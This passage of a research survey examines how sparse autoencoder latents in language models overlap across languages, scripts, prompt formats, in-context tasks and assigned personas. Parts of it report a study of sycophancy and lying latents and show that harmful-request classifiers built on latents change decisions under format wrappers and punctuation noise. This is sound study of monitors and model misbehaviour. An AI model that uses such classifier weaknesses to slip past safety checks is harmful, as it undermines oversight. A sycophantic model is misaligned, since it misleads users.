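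Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active on the final token at each of its 62 layers. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and had 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. At layer 31, a text had 22.4 active latents on average. Two active sets of n latents with overlap J share 2nJ/(1 + J) of them, so the mean overlaps translate roughly as follows:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared latents out of 22 |
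|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 of 22 active latents, compared with 5 for unrelated sentences. Because the paraphrases have only their meaning in common, this is good evidence that many latents respond to content in both languages. The other ten or so latents in each text depend on how the content is expressed.

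When two texts share only their meaning, the overlap drops over the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. Overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and declines through the second half of the model. Overlap between the two scripts stays high until a sharp drop near the output. Overlap between paraphrases is roughly flat throughout.

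The late declines may occur because later layers prepare the next token, which has to be in a particular language and script. If these layers did this by adding latents for the language or the script, unrelated texts that share only a language or only a script should overlap more there. But Karne found that the overlap between such texts stays roughly flat, and so treats the explanation as tentative. Later layers therefore seem to suppress or replace some latents, which contributes to the decline, unless the added latents respond only to a combination such as Serbian in Cyrillic.

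Tokenization explains little of the difference between scripts. The Cyrillic versions are 5.4 tokens longer on average, but the length difference accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap. The main pattern also held in the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 and in Llama-3.1-8B, although the mean overlap between scripts in Llama was only 0.48.

### Content latents that miss Serbian

Karne's main purpose was to test the labels of individual latents, and the results also bear on how content and context combine. In a pure side-by-side case, a content latent that fires on a sentence in English and Russian should fire on it in Serbian too. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose label on Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, described content. The test was how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

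| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so the true gap between them and Serbian is probably smaller. But the selection doesn't favour either Serbian script, and the two scripts diverge with depth. Their miss rates are almost the same at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate. For example, a layer 40 latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

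Karne suggests that the model handles rarer forms of text less well. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Most Serbian online is in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, but Karne didn't test this explanation directly.

The misses show that some content latents depend on context, but not how. Another latent may fire in place of the missing one, and Karne mentions that it could be a more general latent. The signal could also be weaker in Serbian and fall below the latent's threshold, in which case the model might represent the content in the same way, only less strongly.

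Some misses also reflect bad labels. When Karne inspected 60 misses by hand, 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the labelled concept appeared in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the label also didn't explain why the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions. So a researcher who relied on a label such as "deception" wouldn't know in which languages the latent detects deception, or whether it responds to something else.

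### Other measurements across languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had found a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. They translated paragraphs on a range of topics into French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and counted a latent as active if it fired anywhere in a paragraph. Then they computed the overlap in active latents for each pair of languages at each layer and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

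The features active on translations of the same text overlapped most in the middle of the model, while the features at both ends were highly language-specific. This fits the idea that the first layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, and the last layers turn concepts back into tokens of the right language. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

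A latent can be active in several languages but have more influence in some than in others. Lindsey and colleagues examined prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 latents they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough in every language to remain in the simplified diagrams of how the model reached its answer.

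Several studies of narrower sets of latents also found the most sharing in the middle layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared latents related to safety across languages. In the early layers of all three models tested, the overlap was at most 0.096. In the middle layers of Gemma, it reached 0.43 between the German and Chinese latents for harmless requests. *Qwen-Scope* reports a similar pattern for latents related to toxic text, with large differences between language pairs.

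In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) instead measured how evenly each latent's activity is spread over five languages. In the 12-layer models they trained on different mixtures of languages, the spread was most even in the middle layers, even in a model trained without English. In a 4-layer model, the spread was about equally even in all layers, so the pattern may require a certain depth.

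But overlap between languages does not always peak in the middle layers. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of latents common to several languages rises steadily with depth in Qwen models. In Microsoft's Phi models, the geometric similarity between languages peaks about 31% of the way through the layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, latents shared by 9 to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers.

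The choice of latents can affect the overlap more than the choice of layer. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared text in its native script with the same text in Latin letters, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B. For most languages the overlap was below 0.3 and about equally low at every layer. These results aren't directly comparable with Karne's 0.73 for Serbian, because Verma and colleagues counted only latents whose activity is concentrated in particular languages. In the side-by-side example, counting only the context latents would give an overlap of 0, even though the prompts share all ten content latents.

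Serbians also write in both alphabets, whereas Verma and colleagues used software to convert their Hindi texts to Latin letters, and Karne argues that such converted text is rare in training data. The conversion may therefore make the text unusual as well as change its script. Both results could be correct if changing the script leaves most content latents active but replaces many of the latents that identify the language.

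### Texts from one domain

Texts from the same domain can also share active features, even if their content differs. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, measured this overlap in Gemma 2 2B to detect requests outside a system's intended domain. They averaged each latent's activation over a text, removed latents that fire very often in general, and kept the ten strongest at each layer. The average overlap between texts from the same domain was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again in the late layers.

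This complicates the translation results, because a sentence and its translation share a domain as well as a meaning. Karne matched unrelated sentences for language, script and length, but not for domain, so some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 may come from latents for a domain such as travel writing.

Shaheen and Mendelson's curve has no baseline from other domains, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the shared latents are specific to the domain. To test this, they recorded which latents appeared in texts from the domain and scored new texts by how well they matched this record. They did the same with pairs of latents from neighbouring layers and with chains of three. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a random text from the domain scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Single latents gave 0.84, pairs 0.92 and chains of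 three 0.91. The sequence of latents across layers apparently contains information about the domain that the overlap at one layer doesn't capture.

### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap can be hundreds of times larger than chance and still mostly reflect something other than the property of interest. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies whether sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, uses the same parts of a model as lying. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer and asks if it is correct, while in the lying prompts the model has to say whether a statement is true. Most of the evidence concerns attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, but Pandey also compares the top 100 latents for each task at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

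The two tasks shared 41 of these latents. The dictionary has 65,536 latents, so two random selections of 100 would share only 100 × 100/65,536 ≈ 0.15 on average. The overlap is 269 times larger than that. As a control, Pandey used an unrelated task, which was to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Tasks | Shared latents out of 100 | Jaccard overlap | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
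| Sycophancy and lying | 41 | 0.26 | 269 times |
| Lying and sentiment | 32 | 0.19 | 210 times |
| Sycophancy and sentiment | 24 | 0.14 | 157 times |

Lying shares almost as many latents with film reviews as with sycophancy. Pandey concludes that the shared latents respond to evaluating statements in general, with some emphasis on factual correctness. Comparing the overlap with random selection is misleading because it assumes that every latent is equally likely to be in the top 100, when some latents probably rank highly for any task that asks for a judgement.

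Baselines can also change from model to model. An earlier study with 30 groups of sentences, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), compared Serbian sentences in the two scripts across five sizes of Gemma 3. The overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion), while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from 0.42 to 0.21. The gap therefore grew from 0.08 to 0.44. In the smallest model, a sentence shared only slightly more features with its version in the other script than with an unrelated sentence. Baselines can change between layers in the same way, so the overlap at each layer needs to be compared with a baseline from that layer.

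A good baseline differs from the main comparison only in the property being tested. Averaged over all five models, the overlap was 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The right baseline for measuring how much shared meaning contributes when the script changes is 0.28, because those sentences also share a language. Using 0.19 would attribute the effect of the shared language to meaning. Likewise, a test of whether arithmetic features stay active in the multiple-choice format should compare the plain question with an unrelated multiple-choice question, not an unrelated plain one.

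### Token position and pooling

The active set also depends on the choice of tokens. Many researchers use only the last token because, as *Follow the Features* (2026) explains, it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. However, the last token of a sentence is often a full stop, and *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* found that some of the latents most consistently shared between languages fire on sentence-final punctuation. An unrelated sentence is therefore a better baseline if it ends with the same punctuation.

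The alternative is to combine the tokens, which researchers call pooling. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), taking the mean dilutes signals that are present on only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves them but is more sensitive to outliers. If one pools the latents' activations and counts every nonzero latent as active, both methods give the same set, which contains every latent that fired on any token.

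The set of latents that fire at least once in a text grows with the text's length. Suppose each latent fires on a given token with probability p, independently of the others and of other tokens. After T tokens, a latent has fired at least once with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, and the expected overlap between two unrelated texts of this length is about q/(2 − q). For p = 0.01, the overlap is 0.005 for one token, 0.10 for 20 tokens and 0.46 for 100. Real latents aren't independent or equally common, but longer texts will still tend to overlap more by chance.

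In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported that the overlap in active features between a text and its translation increases with the text's length. This raised a doubt about the results for Claude, because longer texts could simply contain more accidental activations. Alternatively, the model could build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. To distinguish these explanations, they compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs with the last ones, which are about as long. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translated paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. This supports the explanation based on meaning, because accidental activations should affect both positions equally.

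No pooling method is best for every purpose. Karne found that only the last token clearly separated related texts from the baselines. With mean pooling, the curves were erratic, though script still had the highest overlap and shared meaning the lowest. With maximum pooling, all overlaps were close to 1. Shaheen and Mendelson, however, found pooled tokens more stable than the last token. They kept only the ten strongest latents, which may explain part of the difference, because the active set then stays the same size however long the text is.

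### The number of active latents

The number of latents counted affects the overlap too. Pandey repeated the comparison of sycophancy and lying with different cut-offs:

| Top latents per task | Shared | Jaccard overlap | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 1,311 times |
| 50 | 12 | 0.14 | 315 times |
| 100 | 41 | 0.26 | 269 times |
| 200 | 94 | 0.31 | 154 times |
| 500 | 229 | 0.30 | 60 times |

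As the cut-off rises from 10 to 500, the Jaccard overlap almost triples, but its ratio to the overlap expected by chance falls by a factor of more than 20. The same two tasks could therefore look more or less similar on either measure, depending on the cut-off.

A dictionary's L0 has a similar role when one counts every active latent. Karne repeated the main experiment with higher-L0 dictionaries and found the same order of overlaps and similar curves. Dictionaries with 262,000 latents instead of 16,384 also preserved the curves' shapes but lowered the overlaps throughout. The shape of a curve therefore seems more reliable than its height, at least when all the dictionaries have similar settings.

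The shape can also change if L0 varies between layers, as it does in the Gemma 2 dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used. Suppose two prompts share ten content latents and each have five context latents of their own, as in the side-by-side case. If the next layer's dictionary is sparser and misses five of the shared content latents but none of the context latents, the overlap falls from 10/20 to 5/15, even though the model treats the two prompts as before.

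## How do prompt format and in-prompt examples change which features are active?

Putting the label "Prompt:" in front of a sentence doesn't change the sentence's language, wording or meaning. But Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that wrappers of this kind switch off almost half of the latents that were active on the plain sentence and switch on about as many others.

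### Six kinds of change

Mei and Ma used a language model to write 1,000 short English prompts on 12 kinds of content. They changed each prompt in six ways, using five recipes for each way, such as different wrappers, and making three versions with each recipe. They compared the active latents in 27 public dictionaries for eight models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and four Gemma models.

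For each prompt, Mei and Ma chose a phrase that appears in every version and recorded the latents on its last token. Comparing tokens by position, such as the tenth token of each version, would often compare different words, because added text moves the rest of the prompt to later positions. In these models, a token's latents depend only on that token and the text before it, so any difference between versions comes from the earlier text.

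One of the prompts was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." The table shows how each kind of change affected this prompt, with averages over all prompts and dictionaries. Overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the latents active on the original prompt and those active on the changed version.

| Change | Example | Overlap | Original latents that switch off | Latents in the new set that are new |
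|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Adds "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 | 47% | 46% |
| Distracting context | Adds a note to ignore a remark about bicycles | 0.36 | 49% | 49% |
| Instruction about the request | Adds "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% | 45% |
| Format wrapper | Adds "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% | 50% |
| Punctuation noise | Adds a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% | 20% |
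| Word substitution | Replaces "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.78 | 13% | 13% |

Wrappers change far more latents than substitutions do, even though the label leaves the content unchanged and replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets. The overlap for wrappers is 0.38, lower than the 0.50 that Karne found between Serbian and Russian sentences, but the figures come from different dictionaries and mostly different models. Ten of Mei and Ma's dictionaries also use plain ReLU, which probably lowers the overlap because a latent can count as active at a tiny value.

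If the model only added format latents alongside the content latents, the original latents would stay on. None of the 27 dictionaries uses TopK, so the dictionaries don't force them off. Format therefore seems to suppress or replace some content latents. Alternatively, many of the lost latents may never have represented content, and may have responded, for example, to a sentence at the start of the text. Testing an unrelated sentence in the same wrapper would help separate these explanations, but Mei and Ma report no such baseline.

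*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses another check that would be useful here. For latents that fire on a noun but stop firing when compatible adjectives modify it, the paper examines each latent's value before the activation function. A value near zero indicates that the input no longer matches the latent, while a strongly negative value suggests that something is suppressing the latent.

### Which changes recur

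A latent can also drop out of one version by accident, because it was only just active to begin with. To find the latents that respond to a kind of change consistently, Mei and Ma developed the redistribution sensitivity score. For one prompt, one dictionary and one kind of change, it works as follows:

1. Subtract each latent's activation on the original prompt from its activation on every changed version.
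2. Average the sizes of these differences, ignoring their signs, and keep the 400 latents with the largest averages.
3. Average the signed differences for each of the five recipes. Keep a latent only if at least four recipes change it and at least 80% of those changes go in the same direction.
4. Of the latents that remain, select up to 20 with the largest average from step 2. The score is the mean of their averages.

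Suppose the five recipes change one latent by +3, +2, +4, +3 and −1, and a second by +6, −5, +7, −6 and +5. The first latent passes step 3 because exactly 80% of its changes go the same way. The second latent's changes are larger, with an average size of 5.8 compared with 2.6, but step 3 removes it because only 60% of them go the same way.

To compare dictionaries with different activation scales, Mei and Ma divided each dictionary's scores by its mean score across the six kinds of change. The normalized scores were 1.47 for irrelevant context, 1.34 for distracting context, 1.20 for instructions, 1.16 for format wrappers, 0.53 for punctuation and 0.31 for word substitution. In every dictionary, the average for added context and wrappers was higher than the average for the two small edits.

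On new versions made with the same recipes, the selected latents changed in the expected direction 95% of the time. Latents picked at random from the same pool of 400 did so 76% of the time, so all latents that change a lot share much of this consistency. In a harder test, Mei and Ma selected latents without using one of the recipes, then tested them on that recipe. These latents changed in the expected direction 89% of the time, which is good evidence that the changes don't depend on one particular wording.

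For format wrappers, decreases made up 77% of the total change in the selected latents. This again suggests that wrappers weaken existing latents as well as adding new ones.

However, many of the selected latents are not specific to format. The sets selected for two different kinds of change had an average overlap of about 0.35, which means about ten shared latents for two sets of 20. A latent that responds both to "Prompt:" and to a sentence about an office window can't simply represent the wrapper. It may respond to the presence of any earlier text.

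Mei and Ma also tested how added text reaches the target word in Pythia-70M. When they blocked attention to the added text, the response to irrelevant context fell to 5.5% of its original size, and the response to distracting context fell to 9.6%. The response therefore comes mostly from information that attention carries to the target word, and very little of it comes from the word's shift to a later position.

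### What a safety classifier picks up

Latents can change consistently without mattering for anything. As a test of relevance, Mei and Ma trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the latents at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained only on unmodified requests and then froze the classifiers. Each classifier computes a weighted sum,

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

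where aᵢ is the (rescaled) activation of latent i. If a wrapper changes the activations by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the classifier's score changes by exactly w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, so one can calculate each latent's share of the change.

Latents selected by the redistribution score contributed about twice as much on average as those with the largest weights. The selected latents, at most 20 per case, accounted for 43% of the total contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Latents selected for a different kind of change accounted for 33% and 44%, which fits the large overlap between the two sets. Mei and Ma corrected about 72% of the classifiers' errors on changed prompts by setting the selected latents back to their original values.

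These results describe the classifiers, not the language models' output. Mei and Ma set the weights by training the classifiers, and the language model contains no such weighted sum. A latent could get a large weight because it tends to be active on harmful requests, even if the model's later layers don't use it. Resetting the latents changed only the classifier's input, not the residual stream. To learn whether a wrapper makes the model more likely to refuse, one would have to change the latents inside the model and let it generate a response.

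The amount of change in the latents also poorly predicts how much the classifier degrades. In Llama, format wrappers had almost twice the redistribution score of punctuation noise (1.01 compared with 0.57). But they lowered the classifier's margin, which is how far its score is on the correct side of the threshold, by an average of only 0.03, compared with 0.46 for punctuation noise. Wrappers changed 6.9% of the classifier's decisions and punctuation noise changed 7.1%, so wrappers probably moved the score in both directions. A large change in which latents are active can therefore leave the information about harmfulness mostly intact.

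### When examples define the task

In-prompt examples are a stronger kind of context than a wrapper because they can determine the model's task. If the prompt pairs "chair" with "Stuhl" and "ring" with "Ring", the right continuation for "apple" is "Apfel". With different examples, it might be a colour or the plural. Learning a task from the prompt without further training is called in-context learning.

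To look for the task itself, researchers can study task vectors, internal vectors that summarise the examples and can make the model perform the task without them. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) decomposed such vectors from Gemma 1 2B into latents. Encoding a vector directly gave more than ten active latents, most of them irrelevant. A cleaning procedure removed 50–80% of the active latents while preserving the vector's effect on the model's predictions. Some of the latents that mattered also fire on examples of the task in ordinary text, so they don't depend on one question-and-answer layout.

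Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for latents that several in-context tasks share. They used three dictionaries, each with about 65,000 latents, for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The four tasks were:

- Copying: a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
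- Labels: the prompt assigns a label to certain combinations of words, such as "find" to "produce" and "smell", and the model has to give the right label.
- Rules: the model has to complete an invented rule from the examples, such as that every storpist is a stopin.
- Translation: the model has to translate a word after seeing other translations.

Hoang and colleagues made 50,000 prompts per task, all of which the model answered correctly, and recorded the latents on the last token. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts and in nearly all groups of prompts with the same examples or mapping. This left 4 to 78 latents for each task and dictionary.

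The highest overlap was 0.40, between copying and labels in the TopK dictionary. Given the set sizes, this means four of the five copying latents were also among the nine label latents. In the ReLU dictionary, no pair of tasks had an overlap above 0.13, so the amount of sharing depends heavily on the dictionary's training.

None of these latents was in the set for a factual task, naming the country a city is in. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the ReLU dictionary's factual set contains 12,900 latents, and a random selection of 78 would include about 15 of them. But the separation may reflect the two selection methods as much as the model's organisation. Hoang and colleagues selected the factual latents differently, by searching for latents that make the model answer "Japan" when transferred from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris. Transferring a latent that is equally active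 on nearly every prompt makes little difference, so this search would tend to leave such latents out.

The effect of removing the latents is stronger evidence that they matter. Hoang and colleagues set each task's latents to zero on the last token and kept the dictionary's reconstruction error in place. As a control, they removed equally many other latents with similar frequency and strength. Accuracy was 100% before the removal, because they used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. In the TopK dictionary, it fell to:

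| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without the task's latents | Accuracy without control latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

In the other two dictionaries, the drop was also larger than in the control for every task, although the difference was small for copying in the ReLU dictionary (95.7% compared with 98.3%). Hoang and colleagues removed each set as a whole, so the results don't show how much the shared latents contribute compared with the task-specific ones.

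They also removed latents one at a time and compared how the output changed across prompts. Of the 239 latents from the four tasks, counting each task and dictionary separately, only three changed the output in a consistent direction. This makes sense for latents that represent operations, since a copying latent should favour "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car". Only 25 of the 10,632 factual latents had a consistent direction either, but between 14% and 36% of the factual latents, depending on the dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions.

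### Which examples help

Even for the same task, some examples help the model more than others. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for latents whose activation is associated with useful examples. Their four main test datasets covered news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotions in dialogue.

For each of 64 training questions, they sampled 32 sets of examples and measured how much each set favoured the correct answer over the best wrong one, compared with a prompt without examples. They then compared every two sets for the same question. If U is the difference in usefulness and A the difference in a latent's activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, the latent's score is approximately

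mean(U × A) / (standard deviation of A).

A latent has a positive score if it tends to be more active with better examples, and a negative score if it tends to be more active with worse ones. For each dataset, Hao and colleagues kept the 512 most positive and 512 most negative of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B.

The overlap between datasets ranged from 0.044 to 0.112. Two random selections of 1,024 latents would overlap by about 0.03, so most pairs of datasets shared little more than they would by chance. The two kinds of review shared the most, with 207 latents.

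Shared latents also often changed sign between datasets. Of the latents shared by two datasets, 44% were positive in one and negative in the other. Signs were mixed for 61% of the latents shared by three datasets, and for three of the four latents shared by all datasets. Random signs would be mixed in 50%, 75% and 87.5% of cases respectively, so the signs were only slightly more consistent than chance. The same latent can therefore accompany good examples in one task and bad ones in another, which is evidence against a general signal that the examples are useful.

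Hao and colleagues found that latents selected on one dataset helped to choose examples for another, with an average accuracy of 76.1% compared with 77.3% for a dataset's own latents. This is weak evidence of shared features, because in a simpler version of the search, randomly selected latents came within 1.3 percentage points of the chosen ones' accuracy.

The scores are also averaged over tokens that include those of the examples, so a latent may score highly because it fires on a certain kind of example. The scores don't show that the examples change how the model represents the question.

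### Why rewording a template can make little difference

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that format has large effects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given passage. They fitted a simple classifier to each latent's value on the last token. The best latents reached about 80% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the whole residual-stream vector reached about 90%.

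They then reworded the template in five ways. One version used the instruction "respond to the query that follows", and another replaced "Passage" and "Question" with "Excerpt" and "Inquiry". Neither the latents nor the classifier for the whole vector was sensitive to these changes.

Part of the explanation is that Heindrich and colleagues tested a few latents selected because they predict answerability, whereas Mei and Ma counted all active latents. If half of the active latents change, the few that carry a particular piece of information can still be in the half that doesn't change. Mei and Ma's classifiers support this. Format wrappers change many latents but lowered the AUROC for harmful requests only from 0.941 to 0.935 in Gemma and from 0.919 to 0.915 in Llama.

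The templates also differ less from each other than a wrapped sentence does from a bare one, because they all contain an instruction, a labelled passage and a labelled question. A latent that responds to labels in general would be active for every template, but would switch on when someone adds "Prompt:" to a plain sentence. Heindrich and colleagues also used the latents' values before the activation function in this test. A latent that falls slightly below its threshold is no longer active, but its value can still help to predict the answer.

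Changing the content had a much larger effect than rewording the template. Latents that worked on the original passages did badly on a set of yes/no questions and had mixed results on other datasets. Each dataset had at least one latent with an accuracy above 80%, but it was often a different latent. Answerability latents therefore seem to depend more on what the question is about than on how the template words the request.

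### The depth at which format and content meet

None of these studies measures the effect of format at every layer. Mei and Ma sampled three or four layers per model and averaged the overlaps across them, so the 0.38 for wrappers doesn't show whether overlap changes with depth. Added context and wrappers had larger scores than small edits in every dictionary, including those for the shallowest layers sampled, which were the second of six in Pythia-70M and the ninth of 32 in Llama. Context therefore affects the latents on later words well before the end of the model, but this doesn't show that the model has already combined the context with the content.

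Mei and Ma repeated the classifier tests on Llama at two more layers. The selected latents accounted for 63% of the total contribution at layer 8, 58% at layer 16 and 56% at layer 24. The change that affects the classifier may be spread over more latents in deeper layers, but each layer has its own dictionary and classifier, and these differences could also explain the decline.

The in-context tasks give a clearer indication. Removing a latent at layer 12 always subtracts the same decoder direction, scaled by the latent's activation. If the effect on the output still depends on the word to copy or translate, later layers must combine that direction with information about the word. Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, would therefore combine task and content at least partly after layer 12. Hoang and colleagues studied only this layer, so their results don't show how many layers later this happens,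 or whether other latents at layer 12 are already specific to both the task and the word.

The answerability latents are also consistent with a late change. At layer 20, the latents that Heindrich and colleagues found on ordinary passages did considerably worse on equations than those at layer 31, although different layer 20 latents did well on equations. This could be an OR merge, in which separate latents for unanswerable passages and unsolvable equations lead to a more general one, but it could equally come from differences between the two dictionaries. The test with reworded templates covered only layer 31. In *PULSE*, the choice of layer made little difference. Average accuracy varied by at most 4.9 percentage points between layers, and the best layer was 5, 12, 21 or 24, depending on the number of examples.

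Mei and Ma's format wrappers don't change the correct response, so the model can compute the content without using them. A layer-by-layer comparison would need a format that affects the answer, such as multiple choice. Measuring how much the active features overlap between plain and multiple-choice versions of a question at each layer would test more directly where the model combines format and content.

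## Where do personas part from the default assistant?

A chat model answers as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, unless its instructions give it a persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared this default assistant with assigned personas at three depths of one model. They conclude that personas keep a core of latents associated with the assistant, but differ more and more from the default assistant in later layers.

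### Five speakers and a set of stories

The model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Danilov and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 65,000 latents at layers 9, 17 and 22, and had the model write 50 tokens in each of three settings:

- Assistant: the model responds to a user's message without a system prompt (7,500 samples).
- Roleplay: an instruction such as "You are a dog named Poppy" comes before the message. The other personas are Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; and an assembly robot (30,000 samples).
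- Story: the user asks for a story in which a character expresses an emotion (5,000 samples).

The messages in the first two settings came from 100 everyday passages. Each passage had versions for 25 emotions, which the user directed at the model, at themselves or at someone else. When the emotion was directed at the user or someone else, the assistant and the personas received identical messages apart from the added instruction.

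Danilov and colleagues recorded the latents on the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, on "you" in the user's message and on "I" in the response. They then applied four filters:

1. Frequency: a latent has to be active in at least 40% of samples at one of the five boundary tokens, or in 60% at a pronoun.
2. Unevenness: they measured how evenly a latent's frequency is spread over the assistant, the four personas and the stories. The measure, normalised entropy, is 1 for a perfectly even spread, and they removed latents above 0.95.
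3. Wording: a latent at a boundary token has to stay active when the instruction changes, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".
4. Effect: they added or subtracted the latent's decoder direction in the residual stream, which researchers call steering, and generated 72 responses to 12 test prompts. A language model judged which responses showed a consistent change. The responses form six groups of 12, and at least ten had to show the effect in two or more groups.

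These filters reduced the active latents from 11,755 to 108 at layer 9, from 31,357 to 225 at layer 17 and from 26,364 to 196 at layer 22. The judge agreed with a human annotator 92% of the time.

The effect filter is easy to pass, as 36 of 50 random directions also passed it at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. But 69–85% of the random directions had effects that varied too much between groups to classify, compared with 21–26% of the latents.

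### What the speakers share

Danilov and colleagues count a latent as present for a speaker if its average activation for that speaker is at least half its highest average among the five speakers. They also sort the latents by the effect of steering. Tone latents change the style, for example to childlike or gritty, and concept latents bring in a subject such as animals or teaching. Assistant-inducing latents make a persona behave like the assistant.

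| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present for all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 |
| Present for the assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Share of latents present for any one speaker | 53–58% | 35–46% | 26–35% |
| Tone latents | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept latents | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing latents | 8 | 5 | 2 |

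Tone latents become common at layer 17, and concept latents become even more common at layer 22. These increases appear to be real, because the random directions produced tone and concept effects about as often as the latents did at layer 9, but less than half as often at the later layers.

The assistant-inducing latents differ across layers in both number and effect. At layer 9, half of them make the model step out of its role and comment on how it would play the character or write the story. At layer 17, most add assistant habits, such as offering help. One of the two at layer 22 represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, and it fires in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. A layer 17 latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings fires in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers. All but one of the latents for the assistant's habits and identity fire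 in at most 2.2% of story samples.

This is good evidence that personas keep some of the assistant's habits, but weaker evidence that stories lack an assistant core. A latent for comforting the user should fire when a user is upset, regardless of who responds, but not when a user asks for a story, because that user isn't upset. The assistant and the personas also respond to nearly the same messages, which by itself would make them share more latents with each other than with the stories.

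Some personas part from the assistant more than others. To compare them, Danilov and colleagues divided the number of latents that a persona shares with the assistant by the number expected if the two sets of latents were independent. Jane, the teacher, had the highest ratio at every layer, rising from 1.22 at layer 9 to 1.64 at layer 22, while the lowest ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.55.

These ratios and the shares in the table imply that 65–71% of the assistant's latents were also present for Jane at layer 9, and 43–57% at layer 22. For the least similar persona, the share fell from about half to 14–19%. So even the persona most like the assistant has less in common with it at layer 22 than at layer 9, but a teacher stays much closer to the assistant than a robot or a dog does.

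### A switch at layer 9

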